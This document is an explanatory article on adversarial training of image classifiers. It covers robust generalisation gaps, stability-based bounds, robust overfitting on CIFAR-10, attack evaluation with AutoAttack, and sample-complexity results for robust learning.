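# Why robust generalisation is harder to bound than standard generalisation, and what stability analysis can say about it

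## Adversarial training, generalisation gaps and algorithmic stability

Adversarial training teaches machine-learning models, mostly image classifiers, to give the right answer even when someone has made small changes to the input that are meant to cause errors. A network trained this way can withstand almost every attack on its training images and still fail on about half of all new images under the same attack. The gap is much smaller for ordinary training on unaltered images, and theorists have found it hard to prove bounds that capture this difference. Several of their attempts use algorithmic stability, which measures how much a trained model would change if one training example were replaced with another.

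### Adversarial examples and the attack budget

A neural network computes its output from an input x and its weights θ, a large set of adjustable numbers. An example z = (x, y) consists of an input and its correct label y. The clean loss ℓ(θ, z) measures how badly the network does on the unaltered example. It is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one.

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes the network err. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a way to make them that takes very little computation. They calculated whether increasing or decreasing each pixel's value would raise the loss, then shifted every pixel in that direction by the same small amount. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, shifts of 0.25 per pixel raised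 the error rate of one of their networks to 89.4%. After they trained the same kind of network partly on such images, the rate fell to 17.9%.

An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, so any definition of robustness needs an attack budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make in a stated norm (a way of measuring size). The usual choice is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single input value, and the main alternative is the ℓ2 norm, or ordinary Euclidean length. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, the usual budget is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so this budget lets the attacker shift each value by up to eight levels. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, and the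 attacker may change all 3,072 values at once.

The adversarial loss is the clean loss at the worst input that the budget allows:

h(θ, z) = max ℓ(θ, (x′, y)), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The adversary may leave the image unchanged, so h is never smaller than ℓ, and the two are equal at ε = 0. A small h is a strong guarantee because it covers every attack within the budget, including those not yet discovered. Linear models have a formula for h, but for a deep network h is hard to compute because it is the maximum of a function with many peaks. In practice, researchers approximate it with the loss at the worst input that a search procedure can find.

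### The training loop

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated robust training as minimising h and gave the method its standard form, in which each training step has two halves.

1. Attack. Start from a random point within the budget around a training image. Repeatedly move each pixel a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and after each move bring any pixel that has strayed too far back to the edge of the budget. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD.
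2. Weight update. Hold the attacked image x_adv fixed and take an ordinary gradient step of size α on the weights: θ ← θ − α ∇_θ ℓ(θ, (x_adv, y)).

On CIFAR-10 they used seven attack steps of two levels each, within a budget of eight levels.

The weight update ignores that x_adv depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is continuously differentiable and the attack finds the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for their networks, and they justify the update empirically instead. The adversarial loss on the training set fell steadily, and when they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. This clustering makes it unlikely that a gradient-based search will find an input with a much higher loss, though such an input could still exist.

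Any real attack therefore gives a lower bound on h, and measured robust accuracy depends on the attack. One of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks classified 56.1% of test images correctly under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

### Robust error and the two generalisation gaps

The same network classified 87.3% of the test images correctly without an attack. The drop from 87.3% to 45.8% is the difference between clean and robust test error. It is measured on one model and the same images, with and without an attack, and does not involve training data, so it is not a generalisation gap. This difference remains large in recent models. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust CIFAR-10 networks reach 82–94% accuracy on clean images and 27–64% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, at the same budget of 8/255.

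A generalisation gap compares new data with training data and keeps the loss the same on both sides. Suppose that the n training examples z₁, …, zₙ come from an unknown distribution D, and let E stand for the average over new examples from D. Then, in the terms of Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*:

standard generalisation gap = E[ℓ(θ, z)] − (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ, zᵢ)

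robust generalisation gap = E[h(θ, z)] − (1/n) Σ h(θ, zᵢ)

Most theorems bound the expected value of such a gap over the draw of the training set and the randomness of training. If the loss counts mistakes, the gap is the difference between two error rates. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) gives the example of a residual network on CIFAR-10 with about 96% accuracy under attack on its training images and 47% on test images, a robust generalisation gap of 49 percentage points. Part of a gap like this can open late in training, when robust test accuracy falls while robust training accuracy still rises. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*.

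A small generalisation gap does not by itself mean that a network performs well. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave the same answer for every image. With ten equally common classes, such a network is wrong on 90% of both training and test images, attacked or not, so its standard and robust generalisation gaps are both zero.

### Generalisation bounds and excess risk

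Nobody can compute the average over D, because D is unknown. A test set gives an estimate once training is over. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits the gap without a test set, in terms of quantities such as the number of examples n, the number of training steps T and the step size α. Yin and colleagues start from a classical bound which, with probability at least 1 − p over the draw of the training set, holds for every model in a class at once:

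E[h(θ, z)] ≤ (1/n) Σ h(θ, zᵢ) + 2B·C + 3B √(ln(2/p) / 2n)

Here B is the largest possible loss, and C is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well models in the class can fit random noise. For error rates B is 1, and with n = 50,000 and p = 0.05 the last term is only 0.018, so the bound depends mainly on C. If the class is rich enough to produce any pattern of right and wrong answers on the training set, C is one half and the middle term is 1. No error rate can exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning true but uninformative. Yin and colleagues point out that researchers had obtained vacuous bounds for deep networks with all the traditional tools, including algorithmic stability. A vacuous bound may still reflect how the gap changes, for instance by growing with ε as the measured gap does, but that is much weaker than a limit on the gap.

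The generalisation gap is also only one part of what goes wrong when a model does badly on new data. Write R_D(θ) for the average adversarial loss on new data and R_S(θ) for the average on the training set S. Let θ̂ be the weights that training produces, θ* the best possible weights for new data, and θ̄ the best possible weights for the training set. The excess risk is the amount by which θ̂ falls short of θ* on new data, and it splits into four pieces:

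R_D(θ̂) − R_D(θ*) = [R_D(θ̂) − R_S(θ̂)] + [R_S(θ̂) − R_S(θ̄)] + [R_S(θ̄) − R_S(θ*)] + [R_S(θ*) − R_D(θ*)]

The first bracket is the robust generalisation gap. The second is the optimisation error, which measures how far training fell short of the best possible fit to S. The third is never positive, because nothing fits S better than θ̄, and the fourth averages to zero, because θ* does not depend on S. The excess risk is therefore, on average, at most the generalisation gap plus the optimisation error.

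Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, note that anyone can measure how well a model fits its training set, but measuring generalisation takes fresh data. In adversarial training, the optimisation error also seems to be the smaller problem. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, cite experiments in which this error is small, and therefore study the generalisation gap. However, a bound on the gap alone does not show that a model is useful, because an untrained network has an expected gap of zero and a very large optimisation error.

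### Lipschitz and smooth functions

Stability proofs need some limit on how abruptly the loss can change. A function is Lipschitz if its value changes by at most a constant times the change in its input. In optimisation, a function is called smooth if its gradient is Lipschitz. The absolute value |u| is Lipschitz with constant 1 but not smooth, because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. The square u² is smooth with constant 2 but not Lipschitz on the whole line, because its slope grows without bound.

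The loss of a network depends on both weights and inputs, which makes four constants:

| Constant | What moves | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| L | the weights | change in the clean loss |
| β | the weights | change in the weight gradient of the clean loss |
| L_x | the input | change in the clean loss |
| L_z | the input | change in the weight gradient of the clean loss |

L and β govern how far apart two training runs can drift. The input constant L_x governs how much harm an attack can do, since h(θ, z) is at most ℓ(θ, z) + L_x·ε; Wang and colleagues trace the vulnerability of deep networks to the explosion of this constant. L_z is a mixed constant, and the one that matters most for adversarial training. In symbols,

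‖∇_θ ℓ(θ, z₁) − ∇_θ ℓ(θ, z₂)‖ ≤ L_z ‖z₁ − z₂‖,

so it limits how much a change to the image can alter the direction in which the weights move next.

On the right-hand side, *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) measures input changes in the attacker's own norm, while Tian and Mao use Euclidean length. A change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031 and a Euclidean length of 1.74, so a constant from one paper cannot be used directly in the other.

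Real networks also may not have a finite β or L_z. Networks with smooth activation functions can satisfy these conditions, but the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a corner. Xiao and colleagues rely on results showing that very wide ReLU networks are close to smooth. These results help to justify the assumption but don't establish it for the networks people train in practice.

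### Uniform stability and uniform argument stability

Take two training sets S and S′ that differ in a single example, and write A(S) for the weights that a training algorithm A produces from S. The algorithm is γ-uniformly stable if

E_A[h(A(S), z) − h(A(S′), z)] ≤ γ for every such pair S, S′ and every example z.

The average E_A is over the algorithm's randomness, such as the order in which it visits the examples. The definition takes the worst case over everything else. In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) showed that the expected generalisation gap of a γ-uniformly stable algorithm is at most γ in absolute value. The theorem holds for any loss, so it bounds the robust gap when the definition uses h and the standard gap when it uses ℓ.

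An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same weights has γ = 0. At the other extreme is an algorithm that memorises its training examples and errs on everything else. Removing one example from its training set makes it get that example wrong, so for error rates γ is 1, the largest possible value.

Stability requires control only over the model that the algorithm selects, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, whereas the Rademacher bound requires control over every model in a class. The book calls uniform stability "deliberately stringent" and possibly too strong for large networks. Uniform stability is also "oblivious to the data-generating process", as Kuzborskij and Lampert write in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017). They instead use on-average stability, which replaces the worst case over data sets with an average.

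Proofs rarely work with the loss directly. They follow the two weight vectors step by step and bound the distance between them. An algorithm has uniform argument stability δ if

E_A ‖A(S) − A(S′)‖ ≤ δ for every pair S, S′ that differs in one example.

If the loss is Lipschitz in the weights with constant L, then δ-uniform argument stability gives uniform stability with γ = Lδ, as Bassily and colleagues note. The converse fails because reordering a network's hidden units can move its weight vector a long way without changing its outputs, so a large δ does not prove that a model generalises badly.

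### A linear classifier under attack

For a linear classifier all of this fits on one page. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and let the classifier answer with the sign of w·x + b. Its margin on an example is m = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the answer is right. If the attacker shifts input value i by dᵢ, the margin changes by the sum of the terms y·wᵢ·dᵢ. Each term can go no lower than −ε|wᵢ|, and the attacker reaches that value by using the whole budget against the sign of the weight. So the best attack lowers the margin by exactly

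ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …),

whatever the image, as long as no pixel runs into pure black or white. If the clean loss is a decreasing function φ(m) of the margin, the adversarial loss is the same function at the reduced margin.

If a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 weights, each 0.01 in size, their absolute values sum to 30.72. An adversarial perturbation with ε = 8/255 can therefore lower the margin by about 0.96. For an image with a margin of 1, this leaves 0.04 and raises the logistic loss, ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), from 0.31 to 0.68, close to the 0.69 of a coin toss. Random noise of the same size per input value would typically move the margin by only 0.017, because most of the changes cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument to explain why inputs with many dimensions are so easy to attack. Attacks with ε = 0.25 raised the error of their logistic classifier for handwritten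 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

The term ε|wᵢ| in the formula also has a kink at zero. As wᵢ crosses zero from below, the attacker's best shift for that pixel flips from one end of the budget to the other, and the slope of the term jumps from −ε to +ε. The clean logistic loss is smooth in the weights, but the adversarial loss is not. *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2021) describes the same problem in linear regression when the weights are near zero. This matters for stability because two training runs can have almost identical weights that lie on opposite sides of zero in one coordinate. Even if both runs use the same training image next, their gradients can differ by up to 2ε in that coordinate, and a single step of size α can leave them up to 2εα apart.

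## Robust overfitting on CIFAR-10: how large the gap is

People usually train neural networks for as long as they can, because error on new data tends to keep falling even after a network fits its training set perfectly. Rice and colleagues found that adversarial training does not work this way. Their CIFAR-10 networks' robustness on new images peaked about halfway through training and then declined.

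### A network that gets worse with training

Their main network was a Wide ResNet, a standard image classifier, with 28 layers and ten times the basic width. They trained it on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training set). Both training and testing used a ten-step PGD attack with steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. The step size α of the weight updates was 0.1 for the first 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50.

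The robust test error (the share of test images that the network gets wrong under attack) dropped to 43.2% just after the first cut in α, then rose to an average of 51.4% over the last five epochs. The robust training error kept falling over the same period, so the robust generalisation gap widened by more than 8.2 percentage points. Clean test error improved from 13.9% to 13.4%, so someone who monitored only clean accuracy would have missed the overfitting.

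These 8.2 points are only the part of the gap that opens late in training. Even at its best, the network misclassifies 43.2% of attacked test images. The 49-point gap in Yin and colleagues' example better shows how large the whole gap can be.

Robust overfitting starts right after a cut in α, so Rice and colleagues tried smoother schedules, including one that lowered α by 0.01 every 50 epochs over a 500-epoch run. Robust test error still rose late in training, and none of these schedules reached as low an error as the abrupt cut did. Larger networks also overfit. Doubling the width lowered both the best robust test error, to 41.8%, and the final one, to 48.8%, but still left a gap of 7 percentage points between them.

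A weak training attack does not explain the result either. Networks trained against a one-step attack sometimes show "catastrophic overfitting", in which they resist that attack but fail against PGD. Running PGD on the training images detects this failure. Robust overfitting occurs under the same attack used in training and cannot be detected on the training images.

### Early stopping and the alternatives

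The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the point in training when robust error on held-out images was lowest. Rice and colleagues tested it on a smaller network, an 18-layer ResNet, using 1,000 held-out training images to choose the weights. The chosen weights had a robust test error of 46.9%, close to the 46.7% possible if the test set had been used to choose them.

They compared this with standard remedies for overfitting, each at the best setting they found. Weight penalties discourage large weights. Cutout blanks out a square of each training image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. The last method adds 500,000 images from outside CIFAR-10, labelled by an ordinary classifier.

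| Remedy | Best robust test error | Final robust test error | Final clean test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.7% | 46.9% | 18.2% |
| ℓ1 weight penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% | 15.9% |
| ℓ2 weight penalty | 46.4% | 51.4% or 55.2% (the paper gives both) | 15.7% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% | 16.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| Extra images | 40.2% | 47.1% | 23.0% |

When training ran to the end, none of the alternatives beat early stopping. Only the extra images clearly improved on it, and only when combined with early stopping, because the robust test error in those runs varied by almost ten points. Very strong weight penalties completely closed the gap between the training and test curves, but the robust test error was worse.

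Early stopping also changes how we should interpret earlier progress. TRADES, a training method that balances clean and robust error, had a reported robust test error of 43.4%, which people took for a substantial advance on PGD training. With the same architecture and test attack, Rice and colleagues got 42.3% from plain PGD training with early stopping. The public TRADES code happened to stop one epoch after its first cut in α. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of a longer schedule, its robust test error rose to 50.6%.

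### Other datasets and larger attack budgets

The same pattern appeared on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The table gives the errors under ℓ∞ attacks that Rice and colleagues measured at the most robust point of training and at the end.

| Dataset | Budget | Robust test error, best → final | Clean test error at the same points |
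|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% → 45.6% | 10.2% → 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% → 51.4% | 13.9% → 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% → 78.6% | 47.3% → 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% → 85.5% | 37.0% → 50.5% |

ImageNet has the largest rise in robust error but is the weakest evidence. The result comes from further training a network that others had released, and the network's robust error fluctuated with a standard deviation of almost nine points over the last five epochs. Its clean error also rose by 13.5 points, so it got worse on both clean and adversarial inputs, whereas the other three networks lost only robustness.

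On CIFAR-10 the rise was much smaller, from 28.4% to 31.1%, for an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 128/255. That budget is about 0.5 in Euclidean length, less than a third of the 1.74 that an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 can reach.

Wang and colleagues trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet with ℓ∞ budgets ε from 0 to 8/255. They used ten-step PGD with steps of ε/4 and measured the gap as robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy. The gap grew with ε, and even a budget of 2/255 made it much larger than in ordinary training. Some stability bounds have a term proportional to ε that is meant to explain this. But a larger ε changes both training and testing, and the experiment does not show how much each change contributes to the gap.

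Their training curves for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet also show that the gap can grow while test error falls, so the two need separate attention. The gap grew throughout training, including the first 100 epochs, when robust accuracy was still rising on test images, but more slowly than on training images.

### What an attack can measure

Because PGD can miss the worst input within the budget, all of these robust errors are lower estimates of the true ones. This holds for training images as well as test images, which makes the error in the gap hard to predict:

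true gap = measured gap + (errors missed on test images) − (errors missed on training images)

A stronger attack never lowers the measured robust error, but it can widen or narrow the gap between training and test error. Suppose PGD finds errors on 4% of training images and 53% of test images, a gap of 49 points. If it misses errors on another 2% of training images and 5% of test images, the true gap is 52 points. If it instead misses errors on 5% of training images and 2% of test images, the true gap is 46 points.

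Even two versions of PGD can disagree. The early-stopped network that scored 42.3% under the 20-step attack from the TRADES code had a robust test error of 43.2% under Rice and colleagues' own ten-step attack. To make results comparable, most researchers now use AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020 and which needs no tuning. It consists of four attacks, as *Auto-ART* (2026) lists them, and an image counts as correct only if the network withstands them all:

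- APGD-CE and APGD-DLR are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and they maximise two different losses.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer.
- Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes. It uses no gradients, so it can succeed where a network's gradients are misleading.

Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published defences with AutoAttack, and many had robust accuracy more than ten percentage points lower than reported.

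How much AutoAttack lowers a score depends on the network. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained with a fast one-step method had a robust accuracy of 51.3% under 50-step PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack. The 8.9-point difference is larger than the late rise in Rice and colleagues' main experiment. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained their networks with ten-step PGD, tested them with 40-step PGD, and expected AutoAttack to lower the score by only about one point.

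AutoAttack too gives only a lower bound on the error. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, therefore also accepts adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence, and lists the lowest known robust accuracy for each network. For example, MeanSparse, an operation that damps small variations in a trained network's internal features, raised the leading CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.3%. According to RobustBench, an adaptive attack reduced this to 73.1%, below the 73.7% of the same network without MeanSparse.

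An upper bound on robust error requires a proof that no input within the perturbation budget changes the network's answer. One small network on RobustBench has both an upper and a lower bound: 32.2% of test images are provably safe and 32.6% withstand AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. But this network classifies only 44.7% of unaltered images correctly, and no such tight bound is available for the most accurate networks.

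### Generated images and scale

Most of the progress since 2020 has come from more training data, and most of that data is artificial. Researchers train a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures, on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images as the classifier, then use it to make millions of new labelled images. This requires no new photographs, and Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, call it arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far.

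The first four rows below come from Huang and colleagues' comparisons, and the last is Bartoldson and colleagues' record network. All errors are for CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. The two numbers in each network's name are its depth and width.

| Network | Generated images | Clean test error | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet 34-10 | none | 15.4% | 44.7% |
| Wide ResNet 28-10 | 1 million | 8.6% | 36.0% |
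| Wide ResNet 28-10 | 20 million | 7.6% | 32.7% |
| Wide ResNet 70-16 | 50 million | 6.8% | 29.3% |
| Wide ResNet 94-16 | 300 million | 6.3% | 26.3% |

Only part of the improvement is due to the data. The networks in the last two rows are much larger than the others, and even the two 28-10 networks were trained for different lengths of time, 800 and 2,400 epochs. The record network was also trained with the TRADES loss and weight averaging.

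Bartoldson and colleagues tried to separate these influences. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted formulas to the test loss. In one of them,

loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. A, B, E, a and b are constants fitted to the runs, and B and E get smaller as the generated images become more realistic. According to the formulas, earlier work used networks too large for the amount of data. A network with 79 million weights, trained according to the formulas, reached 71.6% robust accuracy, while an earlier network with 267 million weights reached 70.7% with the same amount of computation.

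The constant E is the loss that remains when both the network and the dataset grow without limit. Even with perfectly realistic images, it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Approaching that accuracy with the paper's methods would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the record run.

That record, 73.7%, still leads the CIFAR-10 table on RobustBench. The leaderboard has slowed down. None of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks that *VanillaBench* collected for this budget in July 2026 was newer than 2024. Work has continued elsewhere. Huang and colleagues trained classifiers to match some of the diffusion model's internal features as well as to classify its images. With 50 million generated images, this raised the robust accuracy of a vision transformer from 71.3% to 72.0%, close to the record with a sixth as much generated data.

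Robust accuracy is much lower on harder datasets. The best CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench reaches 42.7% at 8/255. On ImageNet, where the usual budget is only 4/255, the record in mid-2024 was just under 60%, and the best of Huang and colleagues' networks reaches 56.4%.

### Whether the gap has shrunk

A leaderboard of test accuracies does not directly show the generalisation gap, because it omits accuracy on the training images, but it does give an upper limit. Training error cannot be negative, so the gap cannot exceed the test error. For the record CIFAR-10 network, the gap under AutoAttack is therefore at most 26.3 points, well below the 49 points in Yin and colleagues' example. The gap has shrunk along with the test error for the best networks, but More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, still call low robust training error with high test error a persistent challenge.

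It is less clear how much of the remaining 26.3% is a generalisation gap. In the runs behind the scaling formulas, the networks trained on almost every generated image only once, so they had little opportunity to memorise particular images. Their error on generated training images should therefore be close to their error on new images from the same generator. In the record run, however, one in eight of the 500 million training samples was a real CIFAR-10 image, so each of the 50,000 photographs appeared more than a thousand times. The network may well do much better on those photographs than on the test set.

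Even with unlimited data, which would close the gap, about ten points of error would remain if the predicted ceiling of 90% is right. Bartoldson and colleagues looked for the cause of this error in the images. Three members of their team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the record network got wrong. They judged 727 of these to be invalid, because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into a convincing picture of something else. If people would classify all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

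Three colleagues are a small sample, but the result suggests that a perturbation within the 8/255 budget is not always harmless to a 32 × 32 pixel image. The invalid images account for 7.3 of the 26.3 percentage points of robust test error, and excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

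## How attacks raise the need for data and model capacity

Most of the progress on CIFAR-10 has come from extra training images, and there is a theoretical reason to expect this. In some problems, learning to classify under attack takes many more examples than learning to classify clean data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a very simple classification problem. Their proof covers every learning algorithm, so no improvement to adversarial training could remove the need for these extra examples in that problem.

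### Two Gaussian clouds

The data form two overlapping clouds of points in d dimensions. To draw an example, toss a fair coin for the label y = ±1 and set

x = yμ + σg,

where μ is a fixed vector that the learner does not know and g is random Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. The vector μ has length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. The noise level σ is a small constant times d^(1/4). A single coordinate therefore carries little information about the label, but all d of them together carry a lot.

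One training example is enough for a good clean classifier. Multiplying the example by its label gives the weights of a linear classifier, w = μ + σg. On new examples the margin averages about d, with a standard deviation of about σ√(1 + σ²)·√d. Since σ² is proportional to √d, the standard deviation is roughly proportional to d, and a small enough constant in σ keeps the error below 1%. With d = 3,072, as for CIFAR-10, and σ² = 20, the margin averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 1,140, so the clean error is about 0.4%.

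The same classifier does badly under an ℓ∞ attack, which lowers a linear classifier's margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Each weight is a signal of size 1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 4.5, so the absolute weights average about 3.7 and sum to about 11,200. An attack with ε = 0.25 therefore removes about 2,800 from the average margin of 3,072, and the robust error is about 40%. Averaging over more examples shrinks the noise in the weights but keeps the signal, and here four examples bring the robust error below 1%.

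Schmidt and colleagues show that for ε up to 1/4 this averaging needs at most on the order of ε²√d examples. Their main theorem is a nearly matching lower bound. If μ itself comes from a standard Gaussian distribution and

n ≤ c·ε²√d / log d

for a certain constant c, then every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is almost as bad as guessing. For a fixed ε, robust learning therefore takes at least on the order of √d / log d examples, while clean learning takes one.

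### Why no algorithm can do better

The proof works because a small training set reveals so little about μ that the attacker can erase all of it.

1. Fix the training set. Given these examples, the remaining uncertainty about μ is Gaussian, with its centre at m = Σ yᵢxᵢ / (n + σ²).
2. For a learner who knows only the training set, new positive examples follow a Gaussian distribution around m, and new negative examples follow the same distribution around −m.
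3. If no coordinate of m is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract m from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution around zero, so any classifier gets half of the attacked examples wrong on average.
4. The coordinates of m have a typical size of √(n/(n + σ²)), and the largest of them is about √(2 ln d) times bigger. The attack therefore fits within the budget as long as n is below roughly ε²σ²/(2 ln d). Since σ² is proportional to √d, this gives the bound.

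The attacker adds the same perturbation to every example of a class and does not even need to know which classifier is under attack.

For d = 3,072, √d / ln d is 6.9, but this leaves out ε² and the constant. With σ² = 20 and ε = 0.25, the formula in step 4 gives 0.08, so the theorem does not rule out robust learning from even a single example. At the same noise constant, d would have to exceed a million for the theorem to rule that out. The theorem shows how the need for data grows with the dimension, but it cannot explain why 50,000 images are too few for CIFAR-10.

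### How much depends on the distribution

A small change to the data can remove the need for extra examples. Schmidt and colleagues also study a data model in which every coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for clean accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more for robustness. But rounding each input value to the nearer of +1 and −1 before classifying it undoes any attack with ε below 1, so one example is then enough for robustness too.

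When Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the networks needed more images to reach any given accuracy under attack than without one. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a layer that rounds each pixel to black or white greatly reduced the number of images a network needed for robustness. Adding a rounding layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

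The lower bound also assumes that the learner has no prior knowledge of μ. Such knowledge would reduce the need for data, and convolutional networks have some of it in their architecture. The extra examples also do not need labels. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier trained on labelled examples from the same Gaussian model to label further examples, and on the order of √d of these close the gap between clean and robust learning.

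### Rademacher complexity under attack

Schmidt and colleagues fix the data distribution and allow any classifier, whereas most generalisation theory fixes a class of models and allows any distribution. One example is the classical bound based on the Rademacher complexity C. C measures how large the best model in the class can make the average of sᵢf(zᵢ), where f(zᵢ) is the model's output on training example zᵢ and sᵢ = ±1 is a random sign assigned to that example.

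Yin and colleagues calculated how an ℓ∞ attack changes C for linear classifiers whose weights have an ℓr norm of at most W. The attack subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from every margin, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the average gains a term of size ε‖w‖₁·|Σsᵢ|/n. A sum of n random signs is typically about √n in size, and ‖w‖₁ can be as large as W·d^(1−1/r). This gives

max(C, cΔ) ≤ C_adv ≤ C + Δ, with Δ = εW·d^(1−1/r)/√n,

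where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With the usual Euclidean limit on the weights (r = 2), the extra term grows as √d. With an ℓ1 limit (r = 1), d drops out. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) describes the general rule from this line of work, which is to limit the weights in the norm dual to the attacker's norm. For an ℓ2 attack, that is the ordinary Euclidean norm.

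The ℓ1 limit helps less than it appears to from the formula, because W limits a different norm in each case. A classifier with 3,072 weights of 0.01 has a Euclidean norm of 0.55 and an ℓ1 norm of 30.72. With n = 50,000 and ε = 8/255, Δ is 0.0043 whichever norm the limit uses. An ℓ1 limit gives a better bound only if a few large weights are enough to classify well. In experiments by Yin and colleagues on MNIST, an ℓ1 penalty reduced robust test error for some models, but Rice and colleagues found it worse than early stopping for CIFAR-10 networks.

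The extra term is also small compared with C. In the Euclidean case, Δ is 0.0078W on CIFAR-10. If a typical image has the length of a uniformly grey one, 27.7, C is between 0.088W and 0.124W, so the attack adds at most 9%. The clean complexity has no explicit factor of √d, but the length of the images also grows with √d. For ReLU networks, Yin and colleagues prove a lower bound on C_adv that contains the same two quantities, the length of the images and ε√d. These bounds show that attacks make generalisation harder, but this increase is far too small to explain why the robust gap is so much larger than the standard one.

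### Learning by majority vote

The VC dimension, an older measure of capacity, is the largest number of inputs to which the models in a class can assign every possible combination of two labels. In ordinary classification, a class is learnable if and only if its VC dimension V is finite, and choosing any model with the lowest training error is then enough. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal showed that attacks do not increase the VC dimension of linear classifiers, as Yin and colleagues note.

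For other classes the penalty can be unlimited. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, start with m inputs, all labelled +1, so far apart that the regions an attacker can reach from them do not overlap. For each subset of these inputs, they define a classifier that outputs +1 everywhere except at one point near each input in the subset. No two classifiers share any of these points, so no pair of points can receive all four combinations of labels, and the VC dimension is at most 1. But an attacker who finds these points can make each classifier fail on exactly its own subset. Under attack, the class can therefore produce every pattern of right and wrong answers on the m inputs, however large m is.

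Montasser and colleagues construct a class of classifiers in which every member has weak points near some of the inputs. Training examples show which classifiers are safe near those examples, but not which are safe near other inputs. The class has VC dimension 1, yet no algorithm that must output a member of the class can learn it robustly, however many examples it gets. Minimising the adversarial loss on the training set, which is the aim of adversarial training, therefore fails on this class.

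A majority vote avoids the problem because no two classifiers share a weak point, so a vote among any three is right everywhere the attacker can reach. Montasser and colleagues proved that some voting procedure works for every class with finite V, but the number of examples in their guarantee can grow exponentially with V. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) replaced this with a linear bound and a much simpler procedure. The procedure draws many random samples from the training set, minimises robust training error on each, and takes a majority vote. If some model in the class has zero robust error, the vote's robust error is with high probability at most on the order of V/n.

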